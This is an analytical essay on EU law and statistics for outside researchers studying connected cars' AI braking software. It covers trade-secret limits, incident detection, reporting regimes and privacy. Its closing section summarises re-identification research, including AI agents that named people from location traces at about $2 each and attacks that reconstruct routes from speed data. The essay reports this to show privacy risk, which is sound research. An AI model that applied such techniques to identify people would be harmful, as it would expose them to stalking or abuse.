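The ban on deriving insights could restrict auditing much more than the ban on competing products does. Articles 4(10) and 6(2)(e) forbid users and third parties to derive insights about the "economic situation, assets and production methods" of the data holder. For users, the ban also covers insights about the manufacturer. The braking software's trained model may be one of the carmaker's most valuable possessions. If it counts as an asset, working out its behaviour from the records might be unlawful even if the university published nothing, because the ban applies to deriving the insight.

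A carmaker could support this broad reading with the ordinary meaning of "asset", since companies commonly treat software as one. The Act sometimes uses the word this way too. Article 2(32) defines "digital assets" as including applications, and Article 2(38) refers to assets protected by intellectual property rights. The carmaker could also point out that the Act's ban on data holders deriving similar insights about users refers to uses that could undermine the user's commercial position. The bans on users and third parties don't mention commercial position, so a carmaker might not have to show that its own was harmed.

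The university could answer that "assets" appears between "economic situation" and "production methods", which suggests that it covers facts about a business and not the behaviour of its products. Recital 27, which explains the ban that applies to data holders, supports this narrow reading. Its example is a company that uses its knowledge of a farm's performance when negotiating to buy the farm's produce. The definitions that the carmaker would cite were written for a different purpose, to help customers switch between cloud services.

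Commentators interpret the ban differently. The law firm Fondia presents it as the Act's response to people who analyse shared data to find trade secrets, although it considers the restriction "rather limited". Another firm, Arthur Cox, describes it as a ban on gaining "economic insights" into the data holder's business. Under that description, the ban would not cover a study of when cars brake.

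The narrow reading is more convincing, mainly because the broad one would leave recital 32 with little effect. Software controls most functions of a modern device, so if its behaviour were off limits, there would be hardly anything left to reverse-engineer. Under the broad reading, a garage would break the law if it used the records for ordinary repair work, such as finding out why a car brakes without reason.

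A court might also take a middle position, allowing insights into what the car does, which its owner can observe anyway, but forbidding insights into how the manufacturer built the model. If the cars misjudged only European road markings, the university might conclude that the manufacturer had trained the model mostly on American roads. That conclusion could count as an insight into production methods even on the narrow reading.

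There is probably no binding answer yet, because the right is new and cases that national courts refer to the Court of Justice of the EU usually take more than a year.

The uncertainty matters because the penalties for a wrong guess are severe. Under Article 11, a third party that uses data for unauthorised purposes must, at the data holder's request, erase the data and compensate anyone who suffered from the misuse. It may also have to stop using "derivative data or services" based on what it learned, if there is a serious risk of significant harm or if stopping would not be disproportionate. The carmaker can make these demands without going to court first. The university could refuse, but it would risk a lawsuit over an unsettled legal question.

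### A security report, an error rate and a copied model

The university could use the records in three ways that carry very different risks. It could report a security flaw privately to the carmaker, publish the rate of false braking, or release a substitute model fitted to the records.

Reporting privately to the carmaker is the safest option. Suppose the records show that the code authorising remote unlocking repeats after 256 messages (an invented flaw), so that a thief could record an old message and use it again. Telling the carmaker reveals no secret to anyone new and should make the cars more secure. The carmaker would have little to gain from suing and would struggle to show that the report had harmed it. The university should still check that its agreement with the volunteers covers reporting security problems, because the volunteers signed up for a study of braking.

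The risk rises sharply if the carmaker ignores the report and the university wants to publish the flaw. Article 5 of the Directive protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. An honest programming mistake is probably not misconduct, but knowingly selling cars with a dangerous flaw might be. This protection blocks only claims under trade secrets law, so the carmaker could still use Article 11 of the Data Act to demand that the university erase the data. A cautious university would describe the flaw in general terms and give the details to the authority that approves vehicles.

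The rate of false braking is the safest result to publish. It doesn't help anyone build a competing car or attack an existing one, and it describes something owners experience. Under the narrow reading of "assets", it is clearly lawful. The broad reading could cover it, but a court would probably be reluctant to forbid people to count how often their own cars malfunction.

The carmaker could also argue that the rate itself is a trade secret. In a chapter of Sattler and Zech's collection *The Data Act* (2024), the law professor Tanya Aplin compares the Act to a compulsory licence, which forces the owner of a right, such as a patent, to let others use what it protects. She points out that the Act lets recipients access and use trade secrets but gives them no right to disclose them, because disclosure would destroy the secret. But the carmaker marked only the trigger codes as secret, so it would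 struggle to argue afterwards that a number calculated from the other columns was secret. The Directive also protects freedom of expression and treats independent discovery as lawful.

A lawsuit could delay publication even if the carmaker eventually lost. Under the Directive, a court can order the university not to disclose an alleged secret until the case is decided. It must first consider the public interest and fundamental rights, and it can penalise a company that sues abusively. In a thesis on the Directive, Dubey (2026) argues that it sets only minimum standards and that national procedures differ, so the length of the delay may depend on the country.

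Releasing the substitute model as open source is the riskiest of the three. The model is only software, so it is not a connected product. But an open-source licence, as most people use the term, must let anyone use the software for any purpose, so the university could not stop a rival carmaker from putting the model in its own cars. The university could argue that it never intended to develop a competing car, but the carmaker would reply that the university had done much of the development and given it away.

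The model is also more likely than an error rate to reveal a trade secret. If it accurately predicts when the cars brake at every speed and in every kind of light, anyone can query it thousands of times to recover the engineers' thresholds. Even a court that allowed insights into a car's behaviour might hesitate to allow a substitute model, since its purpose is to reproduce what the original does. If the university lost, it could delete its own copy but not those other people had downloaded. Those people might also be liable if they knew or ought to have known that the model disclosed a secret unlawfully.

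The university could get much of the scientific benefit without releasing the model. It could publish the fitting method, the size of the errors, and the predicted braking probabilities for a few dozen situations that matter for safety. Researchers who wanted to test other situations could send them to the university, which would run the model and return the predictions. The university would have to limit the number of queries, because a rival with enough predictions could train its own copy of the model.

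## How far user data can help detect incidents

A published rate of false braking protects drivers only if somebody acts on it. Before a manufacturer or a regulator can act, someone has to notice the fault and estimate how often it occurs. After an accident, someone also has to explain what the car did. Data from a pool of volunteers' cars can reveal a frequent fault within weeks and measure its rate fairly well. But the pool will rarely include a car that has been in a serious accident, and records from 500 other cars can't show what the crashed car did.

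### What 500 cars can show

The consumer group's 500 cars drive 6 million kilometres a year. At the assumed rate of one false braking per 100,000 kilometres, they produce about 60 events a year, or one every six days, so the chance of at least one in the first two weeks is about 90 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the event, which is difficult because the files have no column for a fault that nobody has thought of. A hard braking on an empty road looks like any other until someone searches for brakings with nothing ahead. A single puzzled driver who phones the group may be as useful as the first month of data, because she tells the researchers what to look for.

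Sixty events also give a usable estimate of the rate. If the brakings happen independently, a count of 60 is compatible with a true average of about 46 to 77, or one false braking every 78,000 to 131,000 kilometres. The group could distinguish this car from a model that brakes falsely once every 300,000 kilometres, but not from one that does so once every 120,000.

Serious crashes are much rarer. Suppose the braking software causes one every 50 million kilometres (also an invented figure). The pool should then expect 6 / 50 = 0.12 crashes a year, and the chance of seeing even one is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11 per cent. The most likely result is a year without a crash, which would prove very little. If the true rate is r crashes per kilometre, the chance of seeing none is

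e^(−6,000,000 × r)

This falls to 5 per cent when r is about one in 2 million kilometres. The group could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the software causes fewer than about one serious crash per 2 million kilometres, a limit 25 times the assumed rate.

The table shows how far the cars would have to drive for three different purposes, and how many cars could drive that far in a year.

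| Purpose | False braking, once per 100,000 km | Serious crash, once per 50 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one | 300,000 km (25 cars) | 150 million km (12,500 cars) |
| Estimating the rate to within about 20% | 10 million km (830 cars) | 5 billion km (420,000 cars) |
| Good chance of detecting a doubled rate | 6 million km (500 cars) | 3 billion km (250,000 cars) |

A large rental company might reach the top figure for crashes. Usually only manufacturers have enough cars for the other two.

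### A doubled rate after an update

A pool of this size is probably most useful for detecting changes. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software halfway through the year and the rate of false braking doubles. The group records 30 events in the 3 million kilometres before the update and 60 in the 3 million after it. The standard error of the difference between two such counts, which measures how much it varies by chance, is roughly the square root of their sum:

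√(30 + 60) ≈ 9.5

The difference of 30 is therefore just over three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 comparisons. Actual counts would vary around 30 and 60, but if the group treats a gap of two standard errors as a detection, it would detect a true doubling almost nine times in ten. It would usually miss a rise of 20 per cent, because the difference between 30 and 36 is less than one standard error.

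This calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which they may not be. When NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Teslas in 2022, drivers reported that it often happened repeatedly in a single drive. If every affected drive contained four false brakings, the 30 and 60 events would come from about 8 and 15 drives, and the gap would shrink to roughly one and a half standard errors. The group should count affected drives instead of brakings, and check whether a few cars account for most of those drives.

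The season could also mislead the group, because an October update comes between summer driving and winter driving, when the sun is lower. If the manufacturer releases the update gradually, to half the cars in October and the rest in December, the group can compare the two halves during November, when they drive in much the same weather. The comparison works best if the manufacturer chooses the order at random. If it starts with the newest cars, the group would also need to know how the two halves compared before October.

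### Volunteers, missing records and false alarms

Owners who have had trouble are more likely to join, and it doesn't take much of this to distort a rate. Suppose all the false brakings come from one car in ten, perhaps because of a badly aligned camera. Each of those cars brakes falsely every 10,000 kilometres, which keeps the fleet's average at one per 100,000. If their owners are four times as likely to volunteer as other owners, their share of the pool is

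(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 31%

The pool would record about 185 false brakings instead of 60, and the group would publish a rate three times too high.

Comparing incident counts before and after an update is more reliable. If the same owners take part throughout, the pool exaggerates both counts by the same factor, so a doubled rate still looks doubled. The group should therefore close its list of participants before the update, or at least leave later joiners out of the comparison. Otherwise, a newspaper article about false braking could prompt many affected owners to join, and the higher count could be mistaken for a fault in the new software.

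To estimate the rate itself, the group needs cars whose owners did not join because of the braking. It could invite a random sample of a motoring club's members and record how many decline, or it could use a rental fleet. It could also recruit for a broad study of driver assistance without mentioning brakes, but such a vague purpose would make it harder to obtain data that the manufacturer calls a trade secret.

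Missing records can be mistaken for a fault. Suppose the cars brake falsely 60 times in each half of the year, but upload only half of these events until a midyear software update and all of them afterward. The file then contains 30 events followed by 60, as if the rate had doubled. To rule this out, the group would have to repeat its dashcam or test-track checks after the update. A crash can also cut the power before the car has sent anything, and even a file that arrives may not be found, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

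Searching for many kinds of event at once would also produce many false alarms. Suppose the group tracks 20 kinds of event in ten kinds of conditions, and after each update tests all 200 combinations at the usual threshold, which gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. If the update changed nothing, the group should expect about ten false alarms. If it caused five real faults, each with an 88 per cent chance of detection, the group should expect four or five true alarms and about ten false ones.

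A standard correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from about two standard errors to 3.7, so the doubled rate of false braking, at 3.2, falls short. The 90 events are still good evidence if the group had planned in advance to test for false braking. If false braking was instead the most striking of 200 results, they are only a hint, which the group could test on the next three months of data. That would be a single test, so the threshold would be about two standard errors again.

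### What owners' reports have achieved

Owners' reports can lead to a recall within days if the fault is sudden and obvious. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the company sent an update late on Saturday 23 October 2021 to cars in a test programme for its Full Self-Driving software. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and false emergency braking. Within hours Tesla stopped the release, and it switched off these features on affected cars or restored older software.

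By that evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes estimated a negative speed for other vehicles, which could trigger the brakes. Tesla began sending out corrected software on Monday and decided on Tuesday to recall 11,704 cars. All but 17 had the correction when Tesla filed its report that Friday. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

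An outside pool would have added little in that case, because the manufacturer received the reports directly, knew every car's software version, and could change the software remotely. Outsiders have more to contribute when a fault persists and the company disputes it.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda in February 2022, when it had 278 complaints of needless emergency braking among about 1.7 million Accord and CR-V cars. Six of the complaints alleged a crash (NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022)). By April 2024 NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, and it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries from all sources, including Honda. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the analysis covers about 3 million cars and puts the number of complaints at 2,876,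 which is probably the total from all sources. No recall appears to have followed.

Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners alleged that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Records from the cars could help settle the dispute. If the speed, pedal position and radar distances show that a car braked hard with nothing within 100 metres, a driver's misunderstanding of the system wouldn't explain the braking.

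Complaints also miss most incidents. In a separate case about 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 106 reports that reached NHTSA and 412 that reached Honda, but only 475 in total once NHTSA had removed duplicates. If the difference of 43 consists of incidents that reached both, the method for counting fish in a lake gives

106 × 412 / 43 ≈ 1,000

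By this estimate, more than half of the incidents reached neither Honda nor NHTSA. The true number is probably higher, because owners who complain to Honda are more likely than others to also complain to NHTSA.

Honda had about four reports for every one that NHTSA received. In the investigation of unexpected slowing, Tesla had about 22 for every one. Perhaps Tesla's customers find it easier to contact the company than the regulator. Whatever the reason, ranking carmakers by complaints to the regulator could be badly misleading.

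A pool of logs can detect incidents with far fewer cars than a complaints system needs. When NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation, it had received 354 complaints in nine months about an estimated 416,000 cars. If each car drove 12,000 kilometres a year, that is about one complaint per 10 million kilometres. The true rate was somewhat higher, because many of the cars were new and had driven less. Even so, 500 owners might file only one complaint a year or none.

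### Official channels in Europe

Several laws already require companies to record or report incidents, but they differ a good deal in what information they cover and who can see it.

| Channel | What it collects | Who sees it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logs | Events that a high-risk AI system records automatically | The companies that hold the logs; authorities on request | No routine reports; companies keep logs for at least six months |
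| EU AI Act incident reports | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other harms | National authorities | Usually within 15 days; 10 after a death |
| EU medical device reports | Incidents that caused, or might have caused, death or serious harm to health | National authorities; the public sees safety notices | Usually within 15 days; 10 after a death |
| US medical device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | The regulator and, with redactions, the public | Usually within 30 days |
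| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced assistance was on | NHTSA and, with redactions, the public | Five days for the most serious; monthly for others |
| Event data recorder in an EU car | A few seconds of data around a crash | National authorities, for accident research | Stays in the car until someone reads it |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 gives professional users, such as hospitals, the same duty. Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73).

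None of these articles applies directly to cars. The European Union's July 2026 amendment left vehicles under their own approval laws, and the only parts of the AI Act that apply to them are the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and a few technical provisions. The approval laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those requirements would include logging, but not the six-month minimum for keeping logs or the incident reports. Some approval rules for automated driving and newer assistance systems already require manufacturers to report safety problems to the authorities, though not to the public.

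The lawmakers treated machinery more strictly than cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the part of the amendment that also moves machines such as factory robots out of the AI Act's main regime. But the Commission must write the substance of the Act's Articles 19, 72 and 73 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will then have to keep logs and report serious incidents, whereas the amendment contains no such instruction for carmakers.

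An insulin pump that uses AI to set doses would normally count as high-risk. The amendment postpones the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. It does not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they probably have no practical effect yet, because they concern only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are also postponed.

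Even in 2028, the new duties will not apply to many pumps, because a manufacturer that has sold a single unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without them until it significantly changes the design. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 whether to limit the logging duties where medical device law already provides equivalent protection. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, while injuries fall under the medical device rules. Most thermostats and robot vacuums are probably not high-risk, since they rarely need an outside body to certify their safety.

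The medical device rules are better suited to finding faults early. In the EU, a manufacturer must report an incident that might have led to death or serious harm, even if the patient was unhurt. It must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, so the law requires a test like the consumer group's for a doubled rate. But the manufacturer does the calculation, and outsiders do not see the data behind it. American reports go into a searchable public database, although it doesn't record how many devices are in use, so nobody can calculate a rate from it alone.

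### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving within certain limits, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

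The current version has applied since June 2025 and is narrower than its predecessors. Under the thresholds in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash involving either technology if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and the company has until the middle of the following month to report some crashes that caused only property damage. NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,400 for automated driving. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

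The order would not cover most false emergency brakings. Emergency braking alone is not a Level 2 system, so the order doesn't apply when a car brakes by itself while the driver is steering and controlling the speed, even if a lorry hits it from behind. If a Level 2 system was on and the lorry only crushed the boot, the company still need not report the crash if no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital.

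The reports are also a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may not learn of a Level 2 crash unless the owner tells it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will know about more crashes, and so will seem to have more. Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three important fields confidential: the version of the system, whether it was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of what happened.

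Several of the fourteen comments that NHTSA received in 2026 asked it to require more. NHTSA declined to require mileage because the order is an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and declined to require independent verification because that would delay the reports. It also declined to require reports of near misses or successful interventions by the system, because of the burden on industry. These are reasonable choices for an agency that can demand further information whenever it opens an investigation, but researchers outside the agency cannot do that.

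### Near misses and missing reports

User data can provide records of near misses. If the group's volunteers have 60 false brakings in a year and no crash, the US order would produce no reports about them, and neither would the AI Act even if it applied to cars. The group would still have 60 records, with speeds and times, and could look for what the brakings have in common.

Researchers should not assume that a fixed share of near misses turn into crashes. In the investigation of Honda's Accord and CR-V, there was about one crash for every 61 reports, if the total of 2,876 reports is right. For the Insight and Passport, there were 3 crashes in 475 reports, or one in 158. For Teslas that slowed unexpectedly, NHTSA found no collisions among about 25,900 reports, which suggests a rate below one in 8,600.

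Part of the difference may come from who complains, since drivers who have crashed have more reason to file a complaint. But the events also differed. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and the investigation did not cover emergency braking. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not ruled out a defect. A group that counted false brakings without measuring how hard the cars braked could greatly overstate or understate the danger.

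Owners can also use their records to check whether a manufacturer reports every crash it should. An American rental company whose 50,000 cars drove 600 million kilometres in a year would expect 12 serious crashes at the assumed rate. If its records showed that a Level 2 system was on in all 12, it could look for them in NHTSA's public file by model, month and the visible part of the vehicle's identification number. If it found only nine, the manufacturer might have hidden the other three or never learned of them. The rental company could send those three to NHTSA, which checks manufacturers' reports against police records, news stories and complaints to find missing crashes. A pool of 500 cars would be far too small for this check.

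### Event data recorders

An event data recorder is a device in a car that stores a few seconds of data around a crash. EU law has required one in every new passenger car since July 2024. The recorder stores the car's speed, braking and the state of its safety systems for about five seconds before the impact, and the owner can't switch it off.

When a car brakes falsely without a collision, the recorder will usually contain nothing. Under the international rules behind the requirement, recording is triggered when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires. The car in the braking case slowed from 120 to 70 km/h in two seconds, which is violent for the driver, but its speed changed by less than 4 km/h in any 150 milliseconds, less than half the threshold.

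After a crash, a car's event data recorder may be the best evidence of what the car did, but EU lawmakers designed it for statistics. It must not store anything that identifies the car or its owner, and the law provides for national authorities to receive the data only for accident research and analysis. An owner could argue that the Data Act still entitles her to the data, since her car generated it and manufacturers must build in a standard connection for reading it. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. In the United States, a 2015 law makes the recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee.

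### Public bodies and the Data Act

Authorities have a separate route to companies' data. Recital 5 of the European Union's Data Act describes a duty to supply public bodies with the data they need for a specific task in the public interest "where there is an exceptional need", and Chapter V sets out the details. The chapter covers any data a private company holds, so the exclusion of inferred data does not apply. An authority could therefore, in principle, demand the object labels that the consumer group cannot get. The authority may also share the data with non-profit researchers for compatible purposes.

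However, an authority investigating false braking would struggle to meet the conditions. A fault in one model of car is unlikely to count as a public emergency. Outside emergencies, the authority can demand only non-personal data, only for a task that the law expressly assigns to it, and only after exhausting every other means of getting the data. The bodies that approve and inspect vehicles already have powers to question manufacturers, so they would rarely exhaust their other means. A statistical office studying road safety might have a better case.

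The pending Data Omnibus would close most of this route. Greenberg Traurig describes a Council draft that removes the general ground of exceptional need and limits access almost entirely to emergencies, such as epidemics, natural disasters and major cyberattacks, and recovery from them. The Council has since revised its text. If the change becomes law, a road safety agency that wanted braking records from a whole fleet would have to rely on its other powers or, like the consumer group, on the cars' owners.

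### Evidence for a person who has been hurt

A person injured by a car that braked for no reason needs to show what that car did, not how often such incidents happen. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives her a stronger claim to the manufacturer's records. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older cars stay under the 1985 rules, which contain no such right to evidence.

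Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order can cover trade secrets and derived data, such as the object labels, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep them confidential. If the manufacturer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

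This goes much further than the Data Act, but it comes later and helps fewer people. Only someone who has suffered harm can sue, so it doesn't help a driver who was merely frightened. A claimant also has to make her claim plausible before she sees the manufacturer's evidence, and "the car braked by itself" may not be enough if the manufacturer says she pressed the brake pedal.

Her own records can fill that gap. If she asked for a continuous feed before the crash, or requests the data the next day, she may be able to show the court that the brake pressure rose while the pedal did not move. She could also compare her copy with whatever the manufacturer later disclosed. The consumer group could add that 60 similar braking events occurred across 500 other cars. This would not prove what happened in her car, but it would make her account easier to believe.

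A pedestrian or a driver in another car has no such right to the data, because neither is a user of the car that caused the harm. They would need the owner's cooperation or a court order. The court can also order the owner to hand over her own file, even if it shows that she was speeding, if the manufacturer shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

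## Privacy of the people in the records

The pedestrian who has no right to a car's records may still appear in them. Suppose the car in the braking case has cameras on all sides and saves 30 seconds of video whenever it brakes hard. A clip from the owner's street could show a neighbour leaving for work, a child on a bicycle and the number plates of six parked cars. The car also has a seat sensor that records when somebody sits next to the driver, and a trip log that contains both the owner's commute and her husband's drives to a clinic.

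Other devices also record people who never asked for the data. A thermostat's log shows when a family gets up, a voice assistant may record a guest, and a delivery van's records show how its driver spent the day. If a hospital owns an insulin pump, the hospital is the user, but the records describe a patient's body.

### A legal basis for other people's data

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The Data Act entitles the owner to all the data her car generates, but it "does not create a legal basis" for giving her data about other people (recital 7). The carmaker may therefore supply such data, to her or to a third party, only if the GDPR provides a basis (Articles 4(12) and 5(7)). If the two laws conflict, the GDPR prevails.

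The consumer group has to find a legal basis for each kind of person in the clip. The owner can consent, and so can her husband if someone asks him. The group can't ask the passers-by, because nobody knows who they are. For them, it would probably rely on legitimate interest, which involves a three-step test. The group must have a legitimate aim, it must need the data to achieve that aim, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. Thirty seconds of video around each false braking should pass, because the group can't tell whether the road was empty without seeing it, and a woman who crosses the picture for two seconds loses little if nobody tries to identify her. A year of continuous video from 500 cars would probably fail, since nearly all of it shows roads where nothing happened.

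The authorities take a similar view of research in general. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) supports a recital in the pending Digital Omnibus proposal that would confirm that scientific research pursues a legitimate interest, as long as researchers meet the other conditions. It adds that a different legal basis may sometimes be more suitable. A public university, for example, may have to rely on its task in the public interest.

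The group would normally also have to tell people that it has their data. The GDPR already exempts researchers who obtained the data from someone else if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the group would have little chance of contacting everyone who walked past 500 cars.

Even with a legal basis, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data, or biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law on research. An insulin pump's records are health data, and the husband's weekly drives to the clinic may be too, if they reveal an illness. A face in a video counts as biometric data here only when someone runs software on it to recognise the person, so the group should avoid doing that. Under recital 35 of the Data Act, a contract is not enough for these categories. A patient who merely accepts a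 study's terms and conditions has not given explicit consent.

Another law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the device, whether or not the data on it is personal. According to recital 36, reading data stored on a connected device requires the consent of the subscriber or user, unless it is strictly necessary for an online service that this person explicitly requested. A volunteer can give this consent when she signs up for a continuous feed. But if "user" means whoever is driving, a friend who borrows the car has not consented. The Digital Omnibus proposal would move the rule for personal data into the GDPR and leave the rule for other data in the Directive. The EDPB and EDPS object that one device can hold both kinds, so people may be unsure or disagree about which rule applies.

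Article 6(2)(b) of the Data Act also forbids third parties to use the data for profiling, unless this is necessary to provide the service the user requested. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as behaviour, health or performance at work. Counting the software's mistakes is not profiling. But the group also has to separate the software's braking from the driver's, and using a model that learns how sharply each driver usually brakes comes close to profiling. The group could argue that the volunteers requested the study and that the study needs the model. However, it is unclear whether joining a study counts as requesting a service, so fitting one model to all the drivers together would be safer.

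### One owner, a household and a fleet

A woman who lives alone and never lends her car is both its user and the subject of most of its data. Her consent covers the trip log and the pedal positions, so only the video and data about occasional passengers need separate treatment. The group could recruit only such owners, but these owners may drive at different times and on different roads from people with families.

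In a shared household, the husband's trips are personal data about him. Recital 34 does not treat the wife as a controller, so she does not have the duties that a company would have. A controller, under the GDPR, is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The consumer group is a controller and needs a legal basis for processing his data as well as hers. If the couple have separate accounts in the car, the carmaker can send her trips without his. Recital 21 calls for separate accounts where relevant, but it also allows several people to share one, in which case the carmaker can't tell their trips apart. The easiest solution is to ask both to sign.

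The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the owner can study the trip log for her own use. She should be more careful with the video, because in *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice of the EU held that a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street could not rely on this exemption.

A company that requests its drivers' records is a data controller, so it needs a legal basis before it makes the request. It should also tell the drivers why it wants the data and how they can exercise their rights. Consent is a weak basis, because a driver who worries about her job can't easily refuse. Legitimate interest is more promising, but the company would have to show that it could not run the study with less data. These duties make fleets less convenient to study.

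### Monitoring under cover of a study

An employer could use a study of AI to watch its staff. For example, a company could commission a study of the braking software in its vehicles, then keep the data to rank its drivers. Researchers need the speed, pedal positions and time to distinguish automatic braking from the driver's own. The same data show who speeds, who brakes late and how long each driver takes for lunch.

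The Data Act does little to prevent this, because it mainly protects the user, and here the user is the company. The company, rather than the drivers, therefore agrees the purposes of the study with the researchers. The profiling ban has an exception for services the user requests, which could include a score for each driver. If a third party breaks the ban, Article 11(5) lets users, but not drivers, demand that it erase the data. The drivers have to rely on the GDPR and on national employment law. In Germany, for example, a company needs its works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees.

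Researchers can design the study so that it is of little use for monitoring drivers. The carmaker should send the records straight to the university, and the company should receive results only for the fleet as a whole. Replacing the drivers' names with codes would not help much if the company saw the records, since it could tell from its rota who left the depot at 6.40. The Uber study avoided the problem because the drivers themselves authorised the requests and an organisation on their side kept the files.

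Families need similar precautions. The American privacy organisation EPIC, in *On the Road to Risk*, warns that connected cars create even greater risks for targets of domestic violence. A controlling husband whose name is on the account can already find out where his wife has been by requesting the car's data. If the carmaker grants requests automatically, as recital 21 envisages, no one will check who was driving. A study could make things worse by sending him a monthly map of where the car braked. The group should leave locations out of the reports it sends to volunteers, ask each regular driver for consent in private, and let each of them withdraw trips without telling the account holder.

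### From a location trace to a name

Experiments with location traces show that records without names can still reveal who people are, and AI has made identifying them much easier. In 2007, the researcher John Krumm took two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, inferred where each of them lived and looked up the addresses in an online phone directory. He named about 5 per cent of the drivers.

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave AI agents a similar task. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. The agents worked out the home from the night-time positions, found its address, and used a public register to check how many households were in the building. The agents then searched directories, company websites and social media for a resident who worked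 near the daytime location.

The agents named 18 of the 43 people correctly and one wrongly. The researchers, who knew the answers, searched by hand and judged that only 25 were identifiable. The agents found 72 per cent of those 25. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24, so someone who had the traces of all 500 cars in the consumer group's pool could try every one for about $1,100.

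Thees and colleagues call this a feasibility result, not an estimate for the whole population. Their sample was small, and real GPS data may be noisier than simulated data. But real traces also contain clues that the simulated ones lacked, such as a weekly evening at a particular sports club.

Someone who already knows a little about a person does not need agents to pick that person out of a set of records. De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of phone records from 1.5 million users. An employer or a former partner will often know four such points.

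Splitting a GPS trace into separate trips, without identifiers that link them, protects people only partly. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) tried to regroup each person's trips in two datasets, starting from four random points per person. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, where 1 means finding all of a person's trips and nobody else's. The median score was 0.72 in one dataset and 0.28 in the other. For the most exposed quarter of people in the first dataset, they typically recovered about 18 of 21 trips, with only one wrong trip.

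Even if the consumer group deletes the coordinates, which it doesn't need for counting false brakings, the speed and pedal columns that it must keep can reveal the route. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CAN-Trace Attack*, recorded only the speed and the accelerator position on 279 trips by three cars in Sydney. They took a speed of zero as a stop and a long release of the accelerator as a turn, and calculated the distance between these points from the speed. Then they searched a street map for a route with the same sequence of distances.

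The method works best if the attacker knows roughly where the car was. When the search area was 5 by 5 kilometres, the ten best guesses together contained 91 per cent of the junctions on the average urban route and 99 per cent on the average suburban one. When it was 30 by 30 kilometres, which covers most of metropolitan Sydney, the single best guess contained 50 per cent of the urban junctions and 37 per cent of the suburban ones. A consumer group's volunteers are spread over a much larger area, but the file may well record each owner's town, which would narrow the search.

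An attacker first has to get the file, and a leak at Volkswagen shows how that can happen. Its software subsidiary, Cariad, had stored movement data from around 800,000 electric cars in the cloud, where outsiders could easily reach it (heise online's *Stored in the cloud*). The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reportedly learned of this from a whistleblower and alerted Cariad in November 2024. According to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*, the positions of 460,000 of the cars were accurate to ten centimetres.

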